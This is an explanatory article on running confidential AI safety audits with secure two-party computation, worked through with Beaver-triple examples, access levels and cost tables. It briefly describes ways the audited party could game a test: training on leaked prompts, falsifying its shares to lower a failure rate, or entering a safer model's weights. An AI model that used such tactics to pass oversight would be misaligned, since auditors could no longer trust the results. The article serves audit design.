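# Testing a Private AI Model with Beaver Triples: What the Protocol Guarantees and What It Costs

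## What auditors and developers each need to keep secret

Secure two-party computation, which cryptographers have worked on since 1982, is a family of protocols that let two parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while each learns only the agreed output. Outside auditors could use it to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model when the auditor needs to keep the test questions secret from the developer and the developer will not hand over the model. Many of these protocols multiply hidden numbers using Beaver triples, which are sets of random values prepared in advance.

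SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits.

Suppose an auditor has written 500 unpublished prompts to test whether a language model will help a user plan a cyberattack. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine its answers, and the developer treats them as a trade secret. The auditor wants only one figure from the test, the share of prompts on which the model gives harmful help. Computing it requires both the prompts and the weights.

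### What each side stands to lose

If the developer reads the prompts, the test can become uninformative, because the developer could train the model to refuse those 500 requests and it might still comply with others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers who know the tests can change a model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws. This can also happen by accident, since prompts stored in a company's logs may end up in later training data.

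Private auditing firms also have a commercial reason to keep their prompts secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that these firms could treat their prompts as intellectual property, which is worth little once the companies under audit have copies. Some prompts are dangerous in themselves. A government's questions about biological weapons, for example, may reveal knowledge that the government wants to keep from spreading.

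The developer's loss would be harder to repair, because a developer cannot recall leaked weights, whereas an auditor can write new prompts at some expense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that whoever steals the weights can also run the model without the filters and monitoring on the company's public product. Weights can leak even when the auditor is honest. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, lists the episode as a case of accidental exposure.

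So each side has a reason to refuse the simplest arrangement, in which one sends its material to the other. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running benchmarks on protected hardware, assumes that model providers do not share weights and that auditors share their data only with regulators.

### How much of a model auditors see

Auditors and companies describe access with three terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). White-box access is full access. The auditor can read the weights and activations, compute gradients (which show how the output would shift if each weight changed a little), and fine-tune the model (train it further).

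Researchers draw the lines between these terms differently. Language models produce logits, which are raw scores for every word or word fragment that could come next. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access to logits as grey-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues include it in the black-box access of their lowest level. The difference matters to developers because an evaluator can infer details of a model's size and architecture from its logits.

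Black-box testing can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of, and it has proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training). The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. For audits that need more, Casper and colleagues described "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Secure computation could in principle provide this, since a protocol can compute gradients on hidden weights just as it can compute answers. In the running case, the auditor sees only one percentage, which is less than ordinary black-box access would show.

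How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access to the model, the audit's duration and methods, and how much of the company the auditor can examine. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine these factors.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with logits and the model's written-out reasoning | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable at once |
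| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, to all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon, and Brundage and colleagues attached "very high uncertainty" to the costs. The levels also differ in how much the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they check a sample for themselves but still assume that nobody is deceiving them. Only AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible at the time of writing.

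In January 2026, they called AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice. Many evaluators had less time than even that level suggests. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

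Access has since widened for a few organisations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work in a secure on-site environment. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Four months is long enough for AAL-2. But safety researchers complained that OpenAI's programme falls far short of the employee-level access that its chief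 executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). There is no agreed standard for settling such a complaint. When Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator in September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

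The RUSI taskforce broke the question down further. Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven things to which a developer can give access:

- queries and their outputs
- the model's internals, to read
- the model's internals, to change
- configuration, such as the standing instructions that the developer gives the model
- training and evaluation data
- the tools and software around the model
- the computing infrastructure

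The taskforce then rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as model theft, tampering, the bypassing of safeguards and stolen credentials. Access to read the model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because an intruder can copy the weights. Access to change the internals is the most dangerous overall. Querying the model is among the least risky kinds of access, but the taskforce still rates its theft risk as medium, because an attacker can collect enough answers to train an imitation, which is called distillation. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. The ratings are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not on incident counts, and the taskforce calls them indicative. Google supported the project.

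Nearly all of this concerns what the auditor might do with the developer's material. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe how much of the model the auditor sees, not how much of the test the developer sees. With ordinary access, the developer sees the whole test, because the prompts arrive on its servers as readable text. An auditor who works on the developer's premises has the same problem if the test runs on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues do ask for test environments in which the audited company can neither observe nor influence the tests. At a workshop in May 2026, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, discussed audits in which neither side shares its material with the other, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. Such audits can use enclaves, areas of a processor that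 the machine's operator cannot read. Secure two-party computation aims to do the same with mathematics, without a special processor.

### The trusted third party

If the auditor and the developer both completely trusted a third person, the developer could give her the weights and the auditor could give her the prompts. She would run the model on all 500 prompts, score the answers by a rule both sides had agreed on beforehand, tell the auditor that the model gave harmful help on, say, 7% of them, and forget everything else.

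No one can be trusted this completely with a model worth billions, so secure two-party computation replaces the trusted third party with messages exchanged between the auditor and the developer. Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with that ideal third party. The protocol keeps the inputs private if each party could have produced a convincing imitation of all the messages it received using only its own input and output. If the auditor could have made up the messages without the developer's help, the auditor cannot have learned anything from them about the weights beyond what the 7% result already reveals.

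The output itself can reveal a lot. Suppose a toy model has a single weight *w* and answers every input *x* with the product *w·x*. An auditor who chose *x* and receives the product can divide by *x* to obtain *w*, and would learn the same thing if a perfectly honest third party had computed the product. One division won't recover the weights of a real model, but its outputs can still reveal information about them. The protocol hides everything except the agreed output, so the two sides have to choose an output that they are willing to reveal. A percentage over 500 prompts reveals little about the weights, while the full logits for every prompt reveal much more.

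### Computing on numbers that nobody can see

To replace the third party, the auditor and the developer need to hold a number jointly without either of them knowing it. The usual method uses whole numbers modulo a fixed number *Q*, which means that counting returns to 0 after *Q* − 1, as on a clock. With *Q* = 10,000, the sum of 9,990 and 15 is 5.

Neural networks compute with decimals, so the parties first convert these into whole numbers by fixed-point coding, which means multiplying every decimal by an agreed scale and rounding. At a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37. If the parties work modulo 10,000, the upper half of the range from 0 to 9,999 stands for negative numbers, so −0.25 becomes −25, which is stored as 9,975. These settings cover values from −50.00 to 49.99, and a result outside that range wraps round and comes out wrong without any warning. Multiplying two coded numbers also multiplies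 their scales, so 0.37 × 0.25 becomes 37 × 25 = 925, which would read as 9.25. The parties therefore have to divide by 100 and drop the remainder, which leaves 9, or 0.09, instead of the exact 0.0925. Real systems use much finer steps. A common modulus is *Q* = 2⁶⁴, which suits ordinary processors, and a scale of 2¹⁶ gives steps of about 0.000015.

Now the developer can hide a number. Suppose it is a bias, a weight that the network adds to an incoming value, and equals 0.37, coded as 37. The developer draws a random number between 0 and 9,999, say 8,214, and keeps it. It sends the auditor the difference, 37 − 8,214, which is 1,823 modulo 10,000. The two numbers are additive shares of 37 because their sum, 10,037, equals 37 modulo 10,000.

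The auditor learns nothing about the hidden number from the share 1,823. If the hidden number were 0, the developer would have sent the same share after drawing 8,177. If it were 5,000, the developer would have sent it after drawing 3,177. Every possible value corresponds to exactly one draw, and all draws were equally likely, so the share fits every value equally well, and even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. The parties need the clock because this argument requires a uniform draw, and nobody can draw uniformly from all the integers.

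The auditor hides its own material in the same way. A language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and one of these might be 0.25, coded as 25. The auditor keeps the share 5,725 and sends the developer 4,300. To add the two hidden numbers, each party adds the shares it holds.

| | Developer's share | Auditor's share | Sum modulo 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, 0.37 | 8,214 | 1,823 | 37 |
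| Input, 0.25 | 4,300 | 5,725 | 25 |
| Result of adding | 2,514 | 7,548 | 62 |

The bottom row holds shares of 62, the code for 0.62, although neither party has learnt the other's number and they have exchanged no messages since handing out the shares. This works because the order of addition doesn't matter, so adding up each column first gives the same total as adding up each row first. Subtraction works the same way, and so does multiplication by a number both parties know, since each can multiply its own share by it.

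Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder. If the developer holds *x*₀ and *y*₀ and the auditor holds *x*₁ and *y*₁, the product is

(*x*₀ + *x*₁)(*y*₀ + *y*₁) = *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₁.

Each party can compute one of these four terms alone. The two in the middle each combine a number that only the developer has with a number that only the auditor has, so the parties must communicate to compute them without revealing their shares. Beaver triples are designed for this step. A network multiplies weights by inputs billions of times for every word it produces.

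How much protection the parties need depends on how they might misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies every message it receives for clues about the other side's input. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. Simple shares like these offer no defence against a malicious party. If the developer in the example announces 2,524 at the end instead of its true share, 2,514, the auditor computes 0.72 instead of 0.62 and cannot detect the error. In a safety test, a developer could make its model's failure rate look lower in the same way.

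An auditor and a developer considering running their test this way therefore need to know what the protocol guarantees each of them and what resources it requires.

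## 1982 to 1991: multiplying hidden numbers with a precomputed triple

Secure two-party computation began with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much money they have. Yao solved it in 1982 in *Protocols for Secure Computations*. He also proved that, for any function of two private inputs, two parties can exchange messages that give them the function's value and almost no other information. The number of bits they send grows in proportion to the number of gates in a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates working on single bits) that computes the function.

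Five years later, in *How to Play Any Mental Game*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended the result to any number of parties. They assumed only the existence of trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. They also introduced the semi-honest party, which they called a "passive adversary". In an election, such a person accepts the majority's decision and doesn't want to falsify the count, but would like to find out who voted for whom.

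So by 1987 cryptographers knew that the kind of private test the auditor wants was possible in principle, but multiplying hidden numbers took far too many computing resources to be practical.

### Why multiplication was expensive

The two cross terms, *x*₀*y*₁ and *x*₁*y*₀, were the difficult part because neither party can compute them alone. Goldreich and Vainish (1987), in *How to Solve any Protocol Problem*, gave a simple way to compute them when every share is a single bit and the parties work modulo 2. Their method uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains whichever of a sender's two values it chooses, without the sender learning which one.

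To compute *x*₀*y*₁, the developer draws a random bit *r* and offers the auditor two values, *r* and *r* + *x*₀. The auditor uses oblivious transfer to take the first if its bit *y*₁ is 0 and the second if it is 1, which hides *y*₁ from the developer. Either way, the auditor receives *r* + *x*₀*y*₁, and the random *r* hides *x*₀ from it. The developer keeps *r*. Because addition and subtraction are the same modulo 2, the two bits are shares of *x*₀*y*₁.

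Each transfer requires computation by both parties. In the version that Goldreich and colleagues proposed, the developer picks a trapdoor function, sends it to the auditor and keeps the key that reverses it. The auditor draws two random points, applies the function to one, and sends back the result and the untouched point, in an order that depends on which value it wants. The developer reverses the function on both, extracts one bit from each answer, and uses these bits to mask the two values. The auditor can remove only one mask, because it knows the reversed value for only one of the points it sent. The developer cannot tell which one, because both points look random.

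Each AND of two shared bits needs two such transfers, one for each cross term. Mohassel and Zhang pointed out in *SecureML* (2017) that a circuit multiplying two *l*-bit numbers has on the order of *l*² gates. A single product of two 64-bit numbers would therefore take thousands of transfers.

### Beaver's change

*Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992), presented at a conference in 1991, moved the slow multiplications to a time before the parties use their inputs. The paper deals with larger groups, whose earlier protocols went through a circuit level by level and ran a full multiplication protocol, with several rounds of messages, at each level. Beaver instead put random numbers into every gate, multiplied them in advance, and corrected the results once the real inputs arrived. The corrections take one round per level. If a multiplication takes 10 rounds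 and the circuit has 100 levels, the older method needs about 1,000 rounds and Beaver's needs about 110.

The parties still carry out as many slow multiplications as before, but they do them all at once, on random numbers unrelated to anyone's secrets. Beaver called the stock of prepared products a "one-time table", after the one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key as long as the message and is unbreakable if nobody reuses the key. To prepare the table, the parties only have to know how many multiplications they will need.

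Cryptographers now call this preparation the offline phase and the computation on the real inputs the online phase. In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of 41 protocols of this type, Sun and Makri say that a 2009 protocol by the cryptographer Claudio Orlandi was the first to make the preparation an independent phase. They say this split has been the most common way to design secure computation since then. Beaver's original scheme gave each wire of the circuit its own random number. The usual two-party version prepares three numbers for each multiplication, called a Beaver triple.

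### One multiplication, step by step

The parties hold additive shares of a weight *x* and an input *y*, modulo a number *Q*. From the offline phase, they also hold shares of two uniformly random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c* = *ab*. Neither party knows *a*, *b* or *c*. The parties can obtain these shares in several ways, with different assumptions about trust, but the online phase is the same for all of them.

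Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. The results are shares of

*e* = *x* − *a* and *d* = *y* − *b*.

The parties send each other these shares and add them up, so that both now know *e* and *d*. This step is called a masked opening, because the parties reveal each value only after subtracting a random mask from it. Since *x* = *a* + *e* and *y* = *b* + *d*,

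*xy* = (*a* + *e*)(*b* + *d*) = *ab* + *ad* + *eb* + *ed* = *c* + *d·a* + *e·b* + *e·d*.

The parties can compute shares of every term on the right without sending anything more. They already hold shares of *c*. They hold shares of *a* and *b* and know *d* and *e*, so each party can multiply its own shares by a known number. Both know *e·d*, and one of them, here the developer, adds it to its share. With the subscript 0 for the developer and 1 for the auditor, the new shares are

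*z*₀ = *c*₀ + *d·a*₀ + *e·b*₀ + *e·d*

*z*₁ = *c*₁ + *d·a*₁ + *e·b*₁

and their sum is *xy*. If both parties added *e·d*, the result would be wrong by that amount. The cross terms of *x* and *y* have disappeared from the online phase. Their place is taken by the cross terms of *a* and *b*, which are already part of *c*.

This example multiplies a weight of 7 by an input of 12, modulo 1,000. The triple is *a* = 345, *b* = 678 and *c* = 910, which is correct because 345 × 678 = 233,910, which is 910 modulo 1,000.

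| | Developer | Auditor | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *x* | 507 | 500 | 7 |
| Input *y* | 900 | 112 | 12 |
| *a* | 200 | 145 | 345 |
| *b* | 300 | 378 | 678 |
| *c* | 500 | 410 | 910 |
| *e* = *x* − *a*, opened | 307 | 355 | 662 |
| *d* = *y* − *b*, opened | 600 | 734 | 334 |
| *d·a* | 800 | 430 | 230 |
| *e·b* | 600 | 236 | 836 |
| *e·d* | 108 | none | 108 |
| Product *xy* | 8 | 76 | 84 |

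The developer's share of the product is 500 + 800 + 600 + 108 = 2,008, or 8. The auditor's is 410 + 430 + 236 = 1,076, or 76. The two shares add up to 84, which is 7 × 12. Each party sent two numbers, and both could send at the same time, so the multiplication took one round. Multiplications that do not depend on each other's results can share a round.

Inside a neural network, the parties keep their shares, 8 and 76, private and use them in the next calculation. If they announced the shares, the developer would learn that the product is 84 and could divide by its own weight to find the input.

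The formula is still in use. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) apply it between the owner of a model and the owner of private data. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (October 2026) describes it as the standard way to multiply in private neural-network computations.

### Why the opened numbers reveal nothing

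The auditor has seen that *e* is 662 and knows that its own share of *a* is 145. It can't learn anything about the weight from these two numbers, for the same reason that it can't from a single share. If the weight is 7, the developer's share of *a* is 200. If the weight is 8, the share is 201, and so on through all 1,000 possible weights. The developer's share was equally likely to be any of these numbers.

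In general, the probability that *e* equals some value *v* is the probability that *a* equals *x* − *v*, which is 1/*Q* whatever *x* is. The same holds for *d* and *b*. Since *a* and *b* are independent, all *Q*² pairs (*e*, *d*) are equally likely for every possible weight and input. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for running language models under secure computation, relies on the same fact when it opens values behind a uniform mask. In his lecture slides *Efficient MPC*, Orlandi (2018) describes the two opened numbers as one-time-pad encryptions of *x* and *y*.

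Each party sees only one share of *c*, which is a uniformly random number, so the share reveals nothing about *a* and *b* even though *c* depends on them. Everything a party receives during the multiplication therefore looks like random numbers it could have drawn itself, which is the test of privacy that cryptographers apply. The proof does not assume that any problem is hard to solve, so it holds against a party with unlimited computing power. Oblivious transfer built from a trapdoor function lacks this guarantee, because a party that could reverse the function could read both of the values being offered.

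The opening does let the developer learn *a*. The developer knows that the weight is 7, so it can compute *a* = 7 − 662 = 345 and work out that the auditor's share of *a* is 145. This does no harm, because *b* hides the input. The only number that connects *a* with *b* is *c*, and the developer has only one share of *c*.

### What happens if a mask is used on two values

The proof requires a new mask for each new value. Suppose the parties multiply a second input, 15, and use *b* = 678 again. The opened number is now 15 − 678, or 337. The developer subtracts the earlier 334 from it and gets 3, which is exactly the difference between the two inputs. The mask cancels out:

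(*y*′ − *b*) − (*y* − *b*) = *y*′ − *y*.

A developer that knows or guesses one of the inputs then has the other as well.

If the parties used the same mask on two prompts, the developer could probably reconstruct most of both. A language model works with tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and uses a table to turn each token into a fixed list of numbers. Wherever both prompts had the same token in the same place, the developer would see a row of zeros. Everywhere else, it would see the difference between two entries in its own table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10 billion ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all.

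### From single numbers to matrices

Most multiplications in a neural network are in matrix products, where the parties can avoid nearly all of the traffic. For example, a matrix *X* might hold 4,096 × 4,096 weights, and a prompt might have 128 tokens, each represented by a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists form the columns of a 4,096 × 128 matrix *Y*. Every entry of *XY* is a sum of 4,096 products, so computing *XY* takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 128, or about 2.15 billion, multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the parties open about 4.29 billion numbers. At 8 bytes a number, each party sends 34 GB for one matrix and one prompt.

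Much of this traffic is unnecessary. Each weight takes part in 128 multiplications, one per token, and separate triples give it a different mask every time. One mask is enough, because the weight is the same number in all of them. Mohassel and Zhang therefore used triples made of whole matrices. The parties hold shares of a random *A* with the shape of *X*, a random *B* with the shape of *Y*, and their product *C* = *AB*. They open *E* = *X* − *A* and *D* = *Y* − *B*, and compute shares of

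*XY* = *C* + *AD* + *EB* + *ED*.

The algebra is the same as before, except that the order of the factors matters. The privacy proof also carries over, because each entry of *A* masks only one entry of *X*, and likewise for *B* and *Y*. The parties now open 16.8 million masked weights and about 524,000 masked inputs, 17.3 million numbers in all.

The weights also stay the same from one prompt to the next, so the parties can open *E* once and keep it. For each new prompt, they reuse *A* but need a fresh *B* and a new *C* = *AB*, and they open only *D*.

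| Method | Numbers opened per prompt | Sent by each party |
|---|---|---|
| A separate triple for each multiplication | 4.29 billion | 34 GB |
| One matrix triple | 17.3 million | 138 MB |
| One matrix triple, with the masked weights kept from before | 524,288 | 4.2 MB |

If each of the auditor's 500 prompts has 128 tokens, keeping the masked weights cuts the traffic for this matrix from 69 GB to about 2.2 GB in each direction, including the first opening. Storage for one prompt falls from 52 GB on each side with separate triples to 143 MB with a matrix triple. Arithmetic does not fall in the same way. After grouping the terms, each party computes two matrix products where an unprotected model computes one. Mohassel and Zhang likewise estimated that each party's computation takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

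Published rules on reuse differ. *Flash* (2024), a protocol for image-recognition networks, requires new triples for every operation. *CryptGNN* (2025), a protocol for networks that process graphs, uses the same mask on the model's parameters for all requests and changes only the mask on the client's data, because reusing the client's mask would reveal how the data changed between requests. Both are safe, but the rule in *Flash* is stricter than necessary, because a mask leaks information only when it covers two different values.

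An audit could break this condition by accident. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model after a first round of tests and the auditor comes back for a second. If the parties reuse *A*, the auditor can subtract one masked matrix from the other to get the exact change in every weight. The auditor also keeps a masked copy of the weights. Anyone who obtains both that copy and *A* can recover the weights, so *A* must remain secret for as long as the weights do.

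### Rescaling after a product

After multiplying fixed-point numbers, the parties also have to divide by the scale. In the earlier example of 0.37 × 0.25, they have to divide 925 by 100 to get 9, but after a secure multiplication no party knows the 925 because each has only a share of it.

Mohassel and Zhang let each party divide its own share and drop the remainder, without sending any messages. For example, the shares 6,250 and 4,675, modulo 10,000, add up to 10,925, which is 10,000 more than the hidden number, 925. The developer divides its share, 6,250, by 100 and keeps 62. To allow for the extra 10,000, the auditor treats its share as a negative number. It computes 10,000 − 4,675 = 5,325, divides by 100 to get 53, and stores −53 as 9,947. The new shares add up to 10,009, which is 9 modulo 10,000, the correct result of dividing 925 by 100 and dropping the remainder. Other shares of 925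 can give 10 instead, because both parties drop a remainder. An error of one unit in the last place is harmless when the steps are fine enough.

The method occasionally fails badly. If the shares are 500 and 425, they add up to 925 without the extra turn, so the auditor's correction is wrong. The parties get 5 and 9,905, which together stand for −0.90. With this product and this small modulus, the method fails about 9% of the time, but a larger modulus makes failure rare. Mohassel and Zhang proved that with 64-bit numbers, and products whose codes stay below 2³², each rescaling fails with a probability of at most one in 2.1 billion.

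They used the method to train models on data that clients had divided between two servers. On two datasets, the accuracy matched that of ordinary training. Their system ran linear regression 1,100 to 1,300 times faster than earlier systems, but part of this gain came from a different training algorithm. For fixed-point multiplication alone, including the time to prepare the triples, their method was 4 to 8 times faster than a Boolean circuit.

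Mohassel and Zhang argued that a single failed rescaling should not affect a trained model, since it spoils only one feature of one sample. A large language model's answer may be more fragile. The parties rescale each of the 524,288 entries of *XY* once, after adding up its 4,096 products, so the chance of a failure somewhere in the matrix could be as high as one in 4,096. A model with 200 such matrices, run on 500 prompts, computes 100,000 of these matrix products. For small values, this gives a calculated upper limit of about 24 expected failures, and larger values fail more often. At a scale of 2¹⁶, each failure would make a number wrong by about 4 billion. Song and colleagues mention function secret sharing, a technique for comparisons and other non-linear steps, as a common way to build the rescaling step.

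### What the basic protocol guarantees

The online multiplications have perfect privacy under three conditions:

- The triples are honest, which means that *a* and *b* are uniform and independent, *c* equals *ab*, and neither party has learnt the other's shares of them.
- No mask covers two different values.
- Both parties follow the protocol.

Under these conditions, neither party can learn anything about the other's numbers from the messages, however powerful computers become. This guarantee covers only the online phase. If the parties produce their triples with a method that a faster computer could break, that computer could also expose the weights and prompts.

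Orlandi explains that if a party breaks the third condition, the other party's numbers stay hidden but the result may be wrong. In the worked example, a party that adds 1 to its share of *e* before sending it changes the other party's result from 84 to 96.

The protocol reveals some facts even when both parties are honest. The two must agree on the shapes of the matrices before they can prepare the triples, so the auditor learns the size of each layer and the developer learns how many tokens each prompt has. Song and colleagues assume that the network's architecture is public. The auditor can hide the length of its prompts by padding them all to the same number of tokens.

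Triples also handle only additions and multiplications, but a neural network needs other operations between its matrix products. No protocol can control what the parties put in. Yao observed in 1982 that a party can always behave as if it had a different input. A developer could therefore enter the weights of a safer model than the one it sells.

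## From 1991: who makes the triples, and what that assumes

An outsider can prepare the Beaver triples, the auditor and the developer can prepare them together with slower cryptography, or a protected chip can do it. The methods differ in the resources they need and in what each side has to take on trust.

### A dealer

The method that takes the least work is to use a dealer, a third party who picks random numbers *a* and *b*, multiplies them, splits all three numbers into shares and gives each side its part. The dealer never sees a weight or a prompt and can leave before the test begins. For the earlier matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the dealer multiplies two random matrices for each prompt, which takes as much arithmetic as the same step in an unprotected model.

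The dealer can avoid sending most of the shares by using a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. The developer gets a 16-byte seed and expands it into its shares of *A*, *B* and *C*. The auditor expands another seed into its shares of *A* and *B*. The dealer has to send only the auditor's share of *C* in full, because the two shares of *C* must add up to *AB*. For a 128-token prompt, that share is 4.2 MB, compared with 143 MB for a full set. However, the online phase is no longer perfectly private, since a party with unlimited computing power could try every seed.

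A dealer who colludes with the auditor can give away the model. The auditor already holds the masked weights, *E* = *X* − *A*, so it only has to add *A* to get *X*. In the earlier example, the auditor saw 662 and the dealer knew *a* was 345. The sum is 1,007, or 7 modulo 1,000, which is the weight. The developer could not detect the theft, because the auditor would do the addition on its own computer. A dealer who colludes with the developer can expose the prompts in the same way, by handing over *B*. A dealer who can read the messages between the auditor and the developer needs no accomplice, so those two have to encrypt their connection.

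The dealer can also falsify the result. If *c* is too large by 1, so is the product. The parties can catch this with the checks that protocols use against cheating parties.

Designers of many fast systems accept these risks. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* notes that Sigma and Orca, two systems that run neural networks privately on graphics processors, rely on a trusted dealer.

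### Oblivious transfer

Without a dealer, each party draws its own shares of *a* and *b*, and they need help computing only the cross terms, *a*₀*b*₁ and *a*₁*b*₀. Because the shares are random, the parties can do this work days ahead.

The 1987 method computed a cross term of two single bits with one oblivious transfer, a secret choice between two values. In 1999 the cryptographer Niv Gilboa extended it to whole numbers, using long multiplication in binary. Suppose the developer holds 5, the auditor holds 6, and they want shares of the product modulo 1,000. In binary, 6 is 110. For each bit, the developer draws a random mask and offers the auditor a choice between the mask alone and the mask plus 5 times that bit's place value.

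| Place | Auditor's bit | Developer offers | Auditor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 731 or 736 | 731 |
| 2 | 1 | 208 or 218 | 218 |
| 4 | 1 | 466 or 486 | 486 |

The auditor adds up the values it took and gets 1,435, which is 435 modulo 1,000. The developer adds up its three masks to get 1,405 and keeps the negative of that, which is 595 modulo 1,000. The two shares add up to 1,030, or 30 modulo 1,000, as they should.

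A 64-bit number has 64 binary places, so a product takes 64 transfers where a Boolean circuit would take thousands. A triple has two cross terms, so it takes 128. An audit can halve this because the developer already knows every weight and can choose all of *a* itself, which removes one cross term.

Even 128 transfers would be slow if each needed public-key cryptography. Sun and Makri describe a remedy called OT extension, in which the parties use public-key cryptography for a few initial transfers and then derive as many more as they like with fast symmetric ciphers and hash functions. The initial transfers, typically 128 of them, carry keys that the parties stretch into long streams of bits. TinyOT, a protocol from 2012, reached 500,000 transfers a second, enough for about 3,900 triples of 64-bit numbers.

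The traffic is harder to reduce. In classic OT extension, the receiver sends 128 bits per transfer and the sender adds a 64-bit correction, or about 3 KB per triple. The parties can group the transfers for a whole matrix, since one bit of the auditor's number can select a mask for a column of weights. Even with this grouping and only one cross term, the example matrix requires about 1.1 TB of traffic per prompt by the same arithmetic.

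Gilboa's method also lets a dishonest sender learn bits of the receiver's number. If the developer offers 466 or 487 in the last row, the product is wrong only when the auditor's bit is 1. The developer can then learn the bit by watching whether the triple later fails a check. MASCOT, a 2016 protocol by Marcel Keller, Emmanuela Orsini and Peter Scholl, limits this leak by making several products at once, each with a different number from the receiver and the same number from the sender. The parties then choose random coefficients and use them to combine the products into one triple. A few leaked bits of the original numbers reveal almost nothing about the combination. MASCOT then authenticates the triple and tests it by using up a second triple.

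### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on encrypted numbers it cannot read. To multiply 5 by 6 this way, the developer encrypts its 5 and sends it. The auditor multiplies the encrypted number by 6, adds a random mask of 58,312, and returns the result, still encrypted. The developer decrypts 58,342 and keeps the last three digits, 342. The auditor keeps −58,312, which is 688 modulo 1,000. The two shares add up to 1,030, which is 30 modulo 1,000. The mask must be much larger than the product, because this encryption doesn't wrap round at 1,000 and a small mask would reveal the product's rough size.

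For a matrix, this takes much less traffic than oblivious transfer. The auditor can encrypt each entry of its share of *B* once, however many weights will multiply it, and the developer returns one encrypted number for each entry of the product. In the example, they exchange about a million encrypted numbers, while oblivious transfer moves more than a terabyte. The main burden is computation, because arithmetic on encrypted numbers is far slower than ordinary arithmetic.

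Orlandi's 2009 protocol used Pascal Paillier's encryption scheme and took 188.4 milliseconds per triple, according to Sun and Makri. SPDZ, from 2012, took 13 milliseconds. It used a scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that can pack many numbers into one ciphertext. Sun and Makri report that MASCOT was a 72-fold improvement on SPDZ, and that LowGear, a lattice-based protocol from 2018, was nearly six times as fast as MASCOT. The last column below applies these rates to the 2.15 billion multiplications in the example matrix.

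| Protocol | Method | Time per triple | One matrix, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlandi, 2009 | Paillier encryption | 188.4 ms | 13 years |
| SPDZ, 2012 | Lattice encryption | 13 ms | 323 days |
| MASCOT, 2016 | Oblivious transfer | about 0.18 ms | 4.5 days |
| LowGear, 2018 | Lattice encryption | about 0.03 ms | 18 hours |

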